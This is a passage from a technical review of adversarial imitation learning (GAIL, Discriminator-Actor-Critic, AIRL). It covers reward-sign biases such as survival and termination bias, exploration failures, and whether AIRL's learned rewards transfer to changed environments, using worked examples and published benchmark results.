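More practice would not correct the mistake, because the learner would find that crossing the pavement always leads back to the road, while steering back sometimes fails. The learner's model uncertainty is about what reward crossing the pavement deserves, and only more information about the expert can reduce it. Requiring the learner to match the recording exactly would not solve the problem either, because that would also forbid steering back.

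The problem would remain even if the reward were not held fixed. Only steps on the road earn reward, and each earns 1, so v(R) is also the discounted number of steps the car spends on the road. That number is 10 in an endless recording without slides. An expert who steers back after each slide would average 9.01, so the learner on the pavement matches the recording more closely than the expert would on an ordinary drive. GAIL's Jensen-Shannon divergence would rank the policies the same way if the discriminator could score every pair separately, because the divergence would then depend only on the share of time spent on the road.

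### Five sources of unseen actions

A learner can come to take an action that no demonstration shows because it tries the action at random during training and the action stays in its policy, or because the action leads to reward later. The discriminator can also generalise between similar state-action pairs, and so reward an action that resembles a demonstrated one. Other possible causes are entropy regularisation, which favours a more random policy, and training that has not converged.

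The learner first comes across actions outside the demonstrations by trying things at random. Orsini and colleagues describe the usual starting point as a policy with random weights, so at first almost nothing the learner does appears in the demonstrations. However good an action is, later reward can't reinforce it if the learner never tries it. In the example, the car has to steer back at least once after a slide before the learner can discover through reinforcement learning that this brings reward.

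Later reward then selects among the actions tried, whether or not the expert would have taken the same route.

The discriminator can also immediately reward an unseen state-action pair that resembles a demonstrated one. The learner may then keep taking the action even if it doesn't lead to a useful state.

Entropy regularisation keeps some probability on actions that are not the best. In the three-action example with an entropy weight of 0.1, a car on the verge that follows the optimal policy cuts across the pavement 83% of the time, steers back about 16% of the time and keeps straight about once in 4,000 choices. At a weight of 1, keeping straight becomes the most likely action, at 36%. The car can earn the bonus for randomness only on the verge, where it has a choice, and at that weight the bonus is large enough to make staying there attractive.

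GAIL's reward changes whenever the learner's behaviour does. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, interpret this as a built-in exploration mechanism. They expect the reward to keep changing in practice because the expert's frequencies come from a finite sample. If training stops before it converges, the final policy may therefore contain actions that earned a high reward a few rounds earlier and that further training would have removed.

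These sources are hard to tell apart in a trained network. Always taking the policy's most probable action removes the randomness that entropy adds, and comparing several stages of training can reveal actions that appear at some stages and not at others. Separating the effect of later reward from that of the discriminator's generalisation is harder, because both change the same Q values.

### Scores without examples

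The discriminator gets both expert and learner examples only for demonstrated state-action pairs that the learner also visits. For a pair without expert examples, the discriminator extrapolates the score. Neural networks tend to score similar pairs alike, so this score depends on which expert pairs the network treats as similar. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) makes the same point about image generation, noting that a learned discriminator may generalise beyond the data because the network is smooth.

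A smooth network can still score actions alike because of similarities that don't matter for the task. Keeping straight on the verge uses the same steering angle as keeping straight on the road, so a network that relies heavily on steering angle might score the two alike. In the version of the example with two verge actions, this does harm if keeping straight on the verge earns more than 0.79 per step, because the learner then does better by staying on the verge for good than by steering back.

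Training can correct a score that is too high, but only after the learner has exploited it. As the car spends more time on the verge, pairs from there make up more of the learner's data, and the discriminator scores them lower. If the discriminator scores a harmless pair too low, the error may last longer, because the learner stops visiting that pair and supplies no new examples of it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the adversarial reward was unreliable where expert data were sparse, and the learner drifted away from the intended behaviour.

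Extrapolation can also help a learner act in places the demonstrations don't cover. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) tested a simulated vehicle trained on only four expert trajectories. Training runs started within a square one metre across, and test runs anywhere in a square 40 metres across. One version used an ordinary policy network. The other planned its route while driving, using the learned cost and an estimate of each state's value, and it coped with significantly more of the unfamiliar starting positions. The planner looked at most three metres ahead, so from distant starts it had to rely on value estimates for places far from the demonstrations. Evidently those estimates were often good enough to guide it from positions where the policy network failed.

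### Why one trajectory can be enough

A learner can choose the right action in an undemonstrated state even if its discriminator does not generalise. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* for a setting with finitely many states, where each state-action pair is scored separately. They wanted to explain why adversarial methods can match an expert after a single demonstration, even on tasks with a thousand steps.

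On the Hopper task with one trajectory, the adversarial learner had an imitation gap of 33 over 1,000 steps, compared with 2,543 for cloning. Over 2,000 steps, cloning's gap grew to 6,241, and the adversarial learner slightly outscored the expert. Over 100 steps, cloning did better, with a gap of 3 compared with 16 for the adversarial learner.

Their method, TV-AIL, minimises the total absolute difference between the learner's and the recording's visit frequencies, summed over all steps of the episode. The proof makes strong assumptions about the task:

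- Every state is either good or bad, and the car, robot or game character can never leave a bad state.
- In a good state, the expert's action earns 1 and can lead to any good state. Every other action earns 0 and leads to a bad state.
- The expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step.
- The learner knows the transition probabilities and finds a policy that minimises the difference exactly.

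Under these assumptions, the learner needs only one trajectory to take the expert's action in every good state at every step except the last, including in states the trajectory never visited. The imitation gap is then at most about min(1, √(S/N)), where S is the number of states and N the number of trajectories. This bound does not depend on the length of the episode, whereas the gap for cloning on the same tasks can grow with the square of the length until it reaches the maximum.

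A two-step example from the paper shows why. Each episode is equally likely to start in good state 1 or good state 2, and the expert's action is equally likely to lead to either one. The expert's two recordings both happen to start in state 1. A cloned policy therefore has no first-step data for state 2 and chooses between the two actions there at random. It picks the wrong action in a quarter of all episodes and loses the reward for both steps each time, so its average total reward is 0.5 below the expert's.

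Let β be the probability that TV-AIL takes the expert's action in state 2 at the first step. The mismatch at that step is 1 for any β, because the recordings contain no visit to state 2 there. A wrong action puts the learner in the bad state at the second step, and the expert never enters that state. The total mismatch is therefore 2 − β, which is smallest at β = 1. The learner thus takes the expert's action without having seen it in that state, and its gap is zero. The theorem excludes the last step of an episode because the action taken there cannot affect any later mismatch.

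Xu and colleagues also tested the method on an artificial task with 20 states, using one trajectory. The gap was 0.71 over both 1,000 and 2,000 steps, while cloning lost almost all the reward. The trajectory gave a very poor estimate of the expert's visit frequencies (the occupancy measure), with a total error of 1,895 out of a possible 2,000 over 1,000 steps. A learner can therefore find a good policy without estimating these frequencies accurately. In this task, it only has to avoid states that the expert avoids.

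This explains robot locomotion only to the extent that a fall resembles a bad state. In Hopper, a fall ends the episode, but not every departure from the expert's action causes a fall. The paper allows for several good actions if reward depends only on the state, and it extends the guarantee to policies that only approximately minimise the mismatch, provided the error is small. The proof does not cover networks that score unfamiliar state-action pairs by similarity.

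The paper includes a counterexample in which actions don't affect the next state. Each episode stays in its starting state, and only the expert's action earns reward. Later steps therefore give no information about earlier choices, and in the worst case the gap grows in proportion to the episode's length.

In such a task, TV-AIL can choose wrong actions even in a demonstrated state. Suppose that episodes last one step and start in states 1 and 2 equally often, but only four of ten recordings start in state 1. If the learner takes a wrong action in state 1 one time in five, the mismatch does not increase, because the expert's state-action pair then occurs in 40% of episodes, exactly as in the recordings. The learner loses 0.1 of reward per episode, although it has four correct examples for state 1.

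### When exploration gets stuck

All of this assumes that the learner finds the better action, which it may not do by random trial. In *Learning from Guided Play*, Ablett, Chan and Kelly (2023) trained a simulated robot arm to stack a blue block on a green one, using Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), a successor to GAIL that reuses old experience. The arm learned to hover above the green block without ever picking up the blue one.

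A model with six states illustrates the failure. The expert reaches the first block, grasps it, lifts it, moves it over the second block and stays there. A shortcut goes directly to the second block with an empty gripper. The true reward is 1 for each step of staying over the second block and −5 for taking the shortcut. Over five steps, the expert's return is 1, while taking the shortcut and then staying for four steps returns −5 + 4 = −1.

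The learner receives +1 for each pair in the demonstration and −1 for every other pair. The full expert sequence would earn 5. The shortcut would earn −1 once and then +1 four times for hovering, a total of 3. The expert's sequence correctly gets the higher learned reward, so a learner that had tried both would choose it.

But suppose the learner happens to try the shortcut first. Its estimated value for the shortcut is then 2.7, while its estimate for the first correct action is still 0. In the next two episodes it starts correctly but drops the block, which earns penalties. After that, the estimates are 0.49 for the shortcut and 0.13 for the correct first action. The learner now prefers the shortcut and has little reason to practise the grasp it would need.

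Ablett and colleagues add demonstrations of simpler tasks, such as opening and closing the gripper, reaching for a block and lifting it. Each task has its own discriminator and policy. A scheduler switches between the policies during training, and all learn from the shared experience. While the arm practises lifting, for example, it gets no useful reward for hovering over the green block, so it collects experience of the steps that DAC avoided.

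When each method received the same total number of expert pairs, the approach reached expert performance on three of four manipulation tasks. On the fourth, moving a block to a marked zone, it fell slightly short of the expert and did about as well as cloning. DAC did very poorly on all four, worse than cloning. Learning was worse when the arm attempted only the main task and the scheduler was off, which supports the explanation that exploration was the problem. The approach requires someone to choose the simpler tasks and record each one separately.

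Other methods look for useful unseen states automatically. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, start from learners that practise mostly inside a world model, a network that predicts what each action will do. To avoid exploiting the model's errors, a cautious learner stays away from states where the predictions are uncertain. It then collects no real data in those states, so the model remains poor where the learner might need to recover.

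RECON trains two policies. The main policy loses reward for entering uncertain states. Uncertainty is measured by how much several copies of the prediction network disagree. The second policy, the explorer, gains reward for uncertainty, scaled by an estimate of whether the main policy could recover. To compute this estimate, the program simulates the main policy for five steps from the end of the explorer's imagined path and checks whether the discriminator's score returns to its usual level. In a real episode of 500 steps, the explorer controls 150, in short bursts. Only the main policy is kept after training.

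Chen and colleagues report better imitation and greater robustness for the same amount of real practice on eight simulated tasks in locomotion, navigation and manipulation. In the invented example, the recovery test would send the explorer to the verge and keep it out of a ditch that no car can leave. The test would not keep the car off the pavement, because the car can always get back to the road from there.

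## How the reward formula changes behaviour in Discriminator-Actor-Critic

The drive in the car example never ends, but most tasks do, for example when the robot falls over, the player loses the game, or the job is finished. The learner then collects no more reward. The designer's choice of reward formula determines the sign of the reward, which affects whether the learner benefits from ending the episode. With the same discriminator, a formula that gives only positive rewards can teach the learner to put off finishing forever, and one that gives only negative rewards can teach it to crash as soon as possible.

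### Three formulas and their signs

GAIL computes its reward as −log(1 − D). Researchers also use log D and log D − log(1 − D). The latter comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a 2017 successor to GAIL.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | always negative |
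| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | either |

All three rewards rise with D, so they rank state-action pairs in the same order. But they differ in sign, which matters because most implementations implicitly assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends. With −log(1 − D), which is positive, the learner gains from every extra step, however badly it behaves. Researchers call this survival bias. With log D, which is negative, the learner loses reward at every step, even when it behaves exactly like the expert. This creates termination bias, because the learner can lose less by ending the episode early.

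An episode for the one-legged Hopper ends when it falls. Suppose D is 0.5 at every step for a learner that hops well, and 0.1 for one that falls on its first step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward log D gives a return of about −69 for hopping for 1,000 steps and −2.3 for falling, so falling gets a much higher return. With −log(1 − D), the return is about 69 for hopping and 0.1 for falling.

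*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed how much of a learner's success can come from the sign of the reward alone. A Hopper learner was given the reward −log(1 − D) from an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every pair. It therefore received 0.69 per step whatever it did, and no information from any demonstration. It still reached a true return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's and more than behaviour cloning achieved.

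### When looping beats finishing

The same bias does harm when the expert finishes quickly. In an example from the paper, a learner starts in state 1 and can move to state 2, where it can go back to state 1 or finish at the goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 to the goal. Suppose the learner currently goes back once before it finishes.

Moving from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the learner's, so D is 0.5 and the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.69. Finishing makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the learner's, which gives a D of 2/3 and a reward of 1.10. The expert never moves back, so that move earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a learned return of 1.78 and the learner's detour has one of 2.44. Looping between the two states for ever would earn 34.8. (The rewards printed in the paper are smaller because it uses base-10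 logarithms.)

Further training of the discriminator does not solve this. If the learner loops forever, its data no longer includes finishing, and D for that move rises towards 1. But finishing is worthwhile only if its reward exceeds 34.5, which requires D to be within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. The reward cannot reach that value if it is capped, for example at 4.6 by limiting D to 0.99.

Moving back does not appear in the demonstrations, but the learner does it to get later reward, just as the car learned to steer back onto the road.

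### Giving the end of an episode its own reward

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) learns a reward for having finished an episode instead of assuming it is zero. When an episode reaches a terminal state, DAC adds a step into an extra "absorbing" state that leads only to itself. In this state, an additional input is 1 and all the other inputs are 0. The additional input is 0 in every other state. DAC does this for both the expert's recordings and the learner's episodes, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert tends to end up in the absorbing state.

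If r_end is the learned reward in the absorbing state, ending the episode adds γ × r_end/(1 − γ) to the return, or 99 times r_end when γ is 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues tried inserting this sum directly, but training was much less stable than when the value network learned it from repeated steps in that state.

In the three-state example, suppose D is 0.5 for both of the expert's moves and for the absorbing state. With the remedy, a learner that finishes earns 0.69 at every step forever, a discounted total of 69.3, whereas one that loops earns 0.69 only at every second step. The remedy also works against termination bias. An expert Hopper that never falls never enters the absorbing state, so D is low there for a learner that does. If D is 0.1, falling on the first step gives a return of −230 under log D instead of −2.3, so hopping is once again better than falling.

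Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on two tasks with a simulated Kuka robot arm and three blocks. The arm had to reach a given block as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People recorded the demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller. A learner with the reward −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state failed completely when given 600 of these recordings. DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators, even though their movements were noisy and not always efficient.

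### Learning from old experience

DAC also needs much less interaction with the environment than GAIL. It stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains the policy with TD3, an off-policy algorithm. Each time it draws an old step from the buffer, it recomputes the reward with the latest discriminator.

The discriminator's examples of learner behaviour come from the same buffer, so it compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies so far, and GAIL's theory no longer strictly applies. Giving more weight to steps that the current policy would be more likely to produce could correct for this, but the weights are hard to estimate and can make training noisy. Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found that the algorithm worked well anyway. They added a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing steeply between similar inputs, because a discriminator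 can easily overfit when it trains on old data.

On the MuJoCo tasks, with four expert trajectories, DAC reached returns comparable to GAIL's with about a tenth of the environment interaction on average. GAIL needed 25 million steps with TRPO and still needed about 10 million with PPO. Within the first million steps, DAC scored higher than GAIL on every task. Following Ho and Ermon, the researchers kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make imitation harder. They note that behaviour cloning is competitive with GAIL when trained on complete trajectories, so these tests don't show that adversarial training is needed when complete trajectories are available.

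Discriminator-Actor-Critic probably needs fewer environment samples because of its replay buffer, not its absorbing state, since Orsini and colleagues saw a similar gain in sample efficiency over PPO with all three off-policy algorithms they tested.

### Neutral rewards

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, raised three objections to DAC. Adding an absorbing state means modifying the environment, which may be impossible when a program can only call a fixed interface. Learning a reward for the extra state may slow training. Most importantly, DAC uses a single absorbing state for all endings, so completing the task and failing it lead to the same state. At a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for being in that state counts 99 times as much as the reward for the last move, yet only the last move's reward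 distinguishes success from failure.

They propose using log D − log(1 − D) without an absorbing state, and call it a neutral reward because it can take either sign. Their argument starts from an idealised discriminator that gives a reward R for every expert action and 0 for every other. One step before the goal, the learner can finish and earn R. Or it can alternate for ever between a wrong move and the right move that undoes it, which earns

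γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

Alternating wrong and right moves forever returns more than the R earned by finishing whenever γ exceeds about 0.618, and at γ = 0.99 it returns almost 50R. If a wrong move earns −R instead of 0, alternating returns −R/(1 + γ), so finishing is always better. A wrong move that ends the episode early also earns −R, whereas the expert's last move would have earned R.

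The test used five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends early only when the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, an episode can also end early in failure. In GoToDoor, for example, opening any of the four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. The learners had 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each from a trained policy. The table gives success rates in per cent.

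| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| DAC | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

Agents with the always-positive reward showed severe survival bias, nearly always wandering until time ran out. On GoToDoor, DAC found the red door about as often as expected by chance, which fits the objection that it cannot tell endings apart. A constant penalty without demonstrations solved Empty, the mirror image of the Hopper result. The neutral reward's lead over log D is less certain because each figure comes from 60 episodes by only three trained agents. The tests also used a version of DAC built on PPO, without the replay buffer.

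Much of the argument depends on an idealised discriminator, which rewards an expert action however often the learner repeats it. With a real discriminator, the neutral reward is at best log(ρ_E/ρ_π), which falls with repetition. If both occupancy measures are scaled to sum to 1, the average of this log ratio over the learner's visits is −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), which is never positive. For a learner who divides its visits 20–80 between two pairs that the expert visits 80–20, the average is −0.83 per step. The "neutral" reward is therefore a penalty on average until the learner matches the expert, and termination bias can return. Kostrikov and colleagues had already described this problem with AIRL, where the discriminator easily recognises the learner early in training and agents often end the episode instead of imitating.

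*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) trains simulated road users with AIRL's reward, and a vehicle's episode ends when it collides or leaves the road. The average reward is typically negative, so here too vehicles often learn to end the episode as fast as possible. A more accurate discriminator makes this worse, because it lowers the reward further.

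An earlier version of the system added a constant 5 to every reward. The new version recalculates the constant in each round of training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. With the same driving model, this change reduced the share of vehicles that collided from 1.09% to 0.67% on one dataset and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another, but on the second dataset the average error in a road user's final position grew from 8.5 to 9.1 metres. If the target is too high, vehicles avoid crashes but drive less like the recorded humans. The best target was 9 on one dataset and 33 on the other, so it still needs tuning for each task.

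### A comparison across ten tasks

Orsini and colleagues (2021) compared all three formulas and a fourth, −h × eʰ, where h is log D − log(1 − D). They drew the other settings at random and judged each formula by the 95th percentile of its results, roughly what a user could expect after trying 13 random configurations. The fourth formula did much worse than the others, possibly because its exponential term can become huge.

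Five of the ten tasks had episodes of variable length. A fall or a dropped pen ended the episode, so longer episodes usually meant better performance. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas when there was no absorbing state, but its advantage disappeared once the researchers added one. They infer that much of the learning had come from the reward's bias rather than from imitation. This casts some doubt on the 2016 results for GAIL, since Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid were among the five tasks. It does not explain GAIL's success on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length.

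With the absorbing state in place, AIRL's reward performed best on every task with demonstrations from trained policies, and log D was only slightly worse. On the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, −log(1 − D) performed best. The human demonstrators chose when to stop, but the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the learner may have been unable to match the demonstrations exactly. GAIL's divergence limits the penalty for visiting state-action pairs that the expert never visits, while the divergence behind AIRL's reward, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), becomes infinite if the learner visits even one such pair. Orsini and colleagues suspect that GAIL's limit helps with human data, but acknowledge that two tasks are too few for a general conclusion.

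Rescaling the networks' inputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 often changed performance more than switching the reward formula or the reinforcement-learning algorithm did, helping on some tasks and hurting on others. On most tasks with artificial demonstrations, the discriminator worked slightly better when it received actions as well as states, but with human demonstrations it worked better with states alone. The researchers think this is because the learner had to make similar movements at a different speed.

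The imitation library, a collection of imitation-learning algorithms, guards against these biases. According to its documentation, it stops with an error by default if a user tries to train GAIL or AIRL on episodes of variable length, because the length of an episode can reveal information about the task's reward that a learner can exploit.

Elsewhere, designers still choose the reward's sign to suit the task. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, improve robot-manipulation policies with a learned reward that uses no discriminator. Success ends the episode in their tasks, so a positive reward could teach the robot never to finish. They therefore cap the reward and shift it so that it is always negative. This is reasonable when only success can end the episode early, but it would be a poor choice for a robot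 that can end the episode by falling.

### Searching for a better formula

Most reward formulas come from mathematical divergences. Chirra and colleagues instead used a language model to search for formulas by trial and error, starting with the four that Orsini and colleagues had compared. In each round, the program picked 20 random pairs of formulas and gave them to GPT-4.1-mini as code, along with each formula's score. The model wrote one new formula for each pair. The program then trained policies with each new formula and kept the ten best formulas for the next round. It tested 200 candidates over ten rounds in about three hours.

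The score was the Wasserstein distance between the learner's state-action pairs and the expert's, which measures how far one set of points must be moved to turn it into the other. The search therefore selected for resemblance to the expert without using the true return. All training used a simplified version of the arcade game Space Invaders from the MinAtar collection.

The winning formula, which the researchers call DAIL, is

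r = 0.5 × sigmoid(h) × (tanh(h) + 1)

where h is again log D − log(1 − D). Since sigmoid(h) is just D, this simplifies to D³/(D² + (1 − D)²). The reward is 0.001 at D = 0.1, 0.25 at D = 0.5 and 0.89 at D = 0.9. Chirra and colleagues think it works because it pays almost nothing for near-random behaviour, which they associate with an h of about −2. There, GAIL's reward is still 18% of its value at D = 0.5, while DAIL's is less than 1%. In tests on Space Invaders, simpler S-shaped formulas that paid more for such behaviour did worse.

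On that game, DAIL reduced the distance to the expert by 20% compared with GAIL, the best of the starting formulas, and raised the normalised true return by 12.5%. The researchers then tested it on two other MinAtar games and five MuJoCo tasks that had not been used in the search. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1, DAIL scored 1.01 on Breakout and 0.66 on Asterix, compared with 0.85 and 0.52 for GAIL. Its scores on the MuJoCo tasks ranged from 0.63 on Reacher, where AIRL's reward did better, to 1.65 on Hopper. Three other adversarial methods also far outscored the expert on Hopper, with scores of about 1.5 or more.

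DAIL's advantage depends partly on how the discriminator is regularised. The MinAtar scores above are for a gradient penalty. Averaged over the three games, DAIL also scored higher than GAIL with weight decay (0.96 against 0.76) and with spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the network can respond to its inputs (0.80 against 0.32). GAIL scored higher without regularisation (0.85 against 0.80) and with a bonus for uncertain discriminator outputs (0.73 against 0.61). A second search on Space Invaders produced formulas of similar shape, so the result was not specific to one run. However, DAIL's formula does not correspond to any known divergence and has no convergence guarantee.

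DAIL's reward is also never negative, so it keeps the survival bias. In the three-state example, it would give 0.78 for the expert's route and 12.6 for looping forever. The benchmarks could not reveal this weakness because the MuJoCo episodes all lasted exactly 1,000 steps, and in the MinAtar games a player who stays alive longer can usually score more.

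## Whether the reward from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning carries over

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) wanted adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the source of the formula log D − log(1 − D), to learn a reward that could train a new policy in a changed environment. GAIL's reward, by contrast, is only a training aid and becomes constant once imitation succeeds. When a wall moves or a robot loses the use of a leg, the expert's recorded actions may stop working even though the expert's goal is the same. A reward that captured the goal would still rank the new actions correctly. Researchers have since applied AIRL to the reasoning traces of language models.

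### Putting the policy into the discriminator

AIRL's discriminator network outputs a number f(s,a), and a fixed formula turns it into D:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

The program already knows π(a|s), the learner's own probability of taking the action, so it only has to learn f. Taking logarithms gives

log D = f − log(exp(f) + π)

log(1 − D) = log π − log(exp(f) + π)

The last term is the same in both lines, so subtracting leaves

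log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

The expected total of this reward over an episode is the expected return under f plus the policy's entropy. Training the policy on it is therefore the maximum-entropy problem from inverse reinforcement learning, with f as the reward function.

The value that f settles on follows from the best possible discriminator, for which D/(1 − D) = ρ_E/ρ_π. AIRL's formula makes the same ratio equal to exp(f)/π. Writing each occupancy measure as the visits to a state, d(s), times the probability of the action there, the learner's π cancels:

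f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s)/d_π(s))

Once the learner visits every state as often as the expert does, the second term is zero and f is the logarithm of the expert's policy. D is then 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL, but f still contains information about the expert. For an expert who takes two actions 73% and 27% of the time, f is −0.31 for the first and −1.31 for the second. Each number is the action's advantage, its Q value minus the state's value V.

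The advantage function is enough for imitation but transfers poorly to other environments. It ranks actions by what the expert preferred in the training environment, so if a wall moves and the best route changes, it still ranks the old route higher.

### Shaped rewards and changed rules

Reward shaping, one of the harmless ambiguities mentioned earlier, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a long episode, the γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which no action can change. The best policy stays the same, so demonstrations from one environment fit a shaped reward as well as the true one.

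The ambiguity causes harm when actions lead to different states than they did in training. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both A and B lead back to S. The true reward is +1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B. A shaped version gives the reward one step earlier, with +1 for taking a in S and −1 for taking b. Both rewards favour a. If the two actions swap effects, so that a leads to B, the shaped reward still gives +1 for a. Over ten round trips, the learner collects +10 under the shaped reward while its true return is −10.

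To prevent this, AIRL splits f into two learned parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term g is the candidate for the true reward. It receives only the state, so it can't encode a preference for particular actions. The h terms have the same form as reward shaping, so they can absorb any shaping. After training, the researchers discard h and keep g.

### What the recovery theorem needs

Fu and colleagues proved that g then equals the true reward plus a constant, which makes it safe to reuse under any transition rules. The proof needs all of the following:

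- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- g also depends only on the current state.
- Each action in a given state always leads to the same next state.
- The states are linked. Two states count as linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and links can form chains.
- Training reaches its optimum, so that f equals the expert's advantage wherever the theorem uses it, and the expert is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense.

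With deterministic transitions the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as the split. Setting the two equal and collecting terms gives

g(s) − r(s) + V(s) − h(s) = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)]

The left side does not depend on s′, so V − h must be the same for all states that s can lead to. Because the environment's states are linked, V − h must then be the same for every state, which makes g − r constant too.

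To see why the links matter, suppose a token on a chessboard has to move to an adjacent square every turn. White squares lead only to black ones and black squares only to white ones, so no white square is linked to a black one. With negligible discounting, adding 1 to the reward on every white square and subtracting 1 on every black square changes no decision, because the two cancel over each pair of moves. In a new game where the token may stand still, a learner with that reward could stay on a white square forever. Allowing the token to stand still during the demonstrations would have linked the colours and removed the ambiguity.

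Fu and colleagues also proved that the restriction to states is necessary, because a reward that works under all transition rules can depend only on the state. But some goals involve actions. For example, a state-only reward cannot penalize a robot for the force it uses unless the state records that force.

The last condition is the hardest to meet with real recordings. In the car example, AIRL has to extrapolate on the verge just as GAIL does, and the theorem does not cover what it extrapolates.

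### The maze and the ant

In random environments with 16 states and four actions, a g that depended only on the state matched the true reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped reward instead.

Fu and colleagues then tried two physical tasks. In the first, a point must reach a target in a small maze, going around a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and then the researchers shrink and disable its two front legs. The table shows average true returns over five runs in the changed environments.

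| Method | Learned reward depends on | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | state | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | state | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's policy, reused | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | – | −8.5 | 315.5 |

(GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories.) In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. The disabled ant reached about 40% of the return available with the true reward, using a gait that no demonstration contained. It turned to face its direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the expert ant ran sideways. No other learned reward got the disabled ant to move forwards.

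The comparison with GAIL is less informative than it looks because Fu and colleagues reused GAIL's policy, which could hardly work with missing legs, instead of training a new policy on its discriminator. Their g was also a linear function of the state, while h was a neural network. A linear function can express "move forwards" if the state includes forward speed, but it can express little else, which may have helped the reward transfer.

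Restricting the reward to states worsens imitation when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 1,811.

### Training again on a frozen reward

A reusable reward should at least be able to train a new policy in the environment where it was learned. It may fail to, because during adversarial training the reward only has to correct the current policy's mistakes. Fu and colleagues noticed that later rounds can erase the parts of the reward that guided earlier policies, so a policy starting from scratch gets poor guidance. To reduce the problem, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

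It seems to have persisted. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present a rival method, TRIRL, which takes a small policy step after each change in the reward and then corrects the reward so that the two still fit together. Their project page, *Trust Region IRL*, lists normalised scores for AIRL's original policy, for a new policy trained on the frozen reward, and for a new policy in a changed environment:

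| Task | Method | Original policy | New policy | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | AIRL | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Maze | TRIRL | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Ant | AIRL | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Ant | TRIRL | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

AIRL's maze result in the changed environment has a spread of ±0.64, so some runs may have gone well. Its original policies were also mediocre in the maze, which suggests that the difficulty began in training, before transfer. Although AIRL did badly, the results support the wider idea of learning a reward and reusing it, since TRIRL's rewards still worked after the same changes.

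*BCIRL Learning Generalizable Reward Functions from Demonstrations* reports a related failure even when the transition rules stay the same. In tasks such as steering a point to the centre of a plane, rewards from earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods overfitted the demonstrations and gave poor guidance from starting positions outside them.

### A defence of AIRL, and its gap

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that critics have tested AIRL unfairly. Many critics trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that adds its own entropy bonus. According to Zhang and colleagues' analysis, this bonus leaves a term in the recovered reward that depends on the policy learned in the training environment, so the reward still depends on that environment's transition rules. They recommend PPO for learning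 the reward and SAC only for training the new policy on it.

They also propose replacing the linking condition with the requirement that P − I have rank n − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. In their three-state example, the middle state leads to all three and the outer two are traps. All the states are linked, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2, and they conclude that AIRL could not recover the reward.

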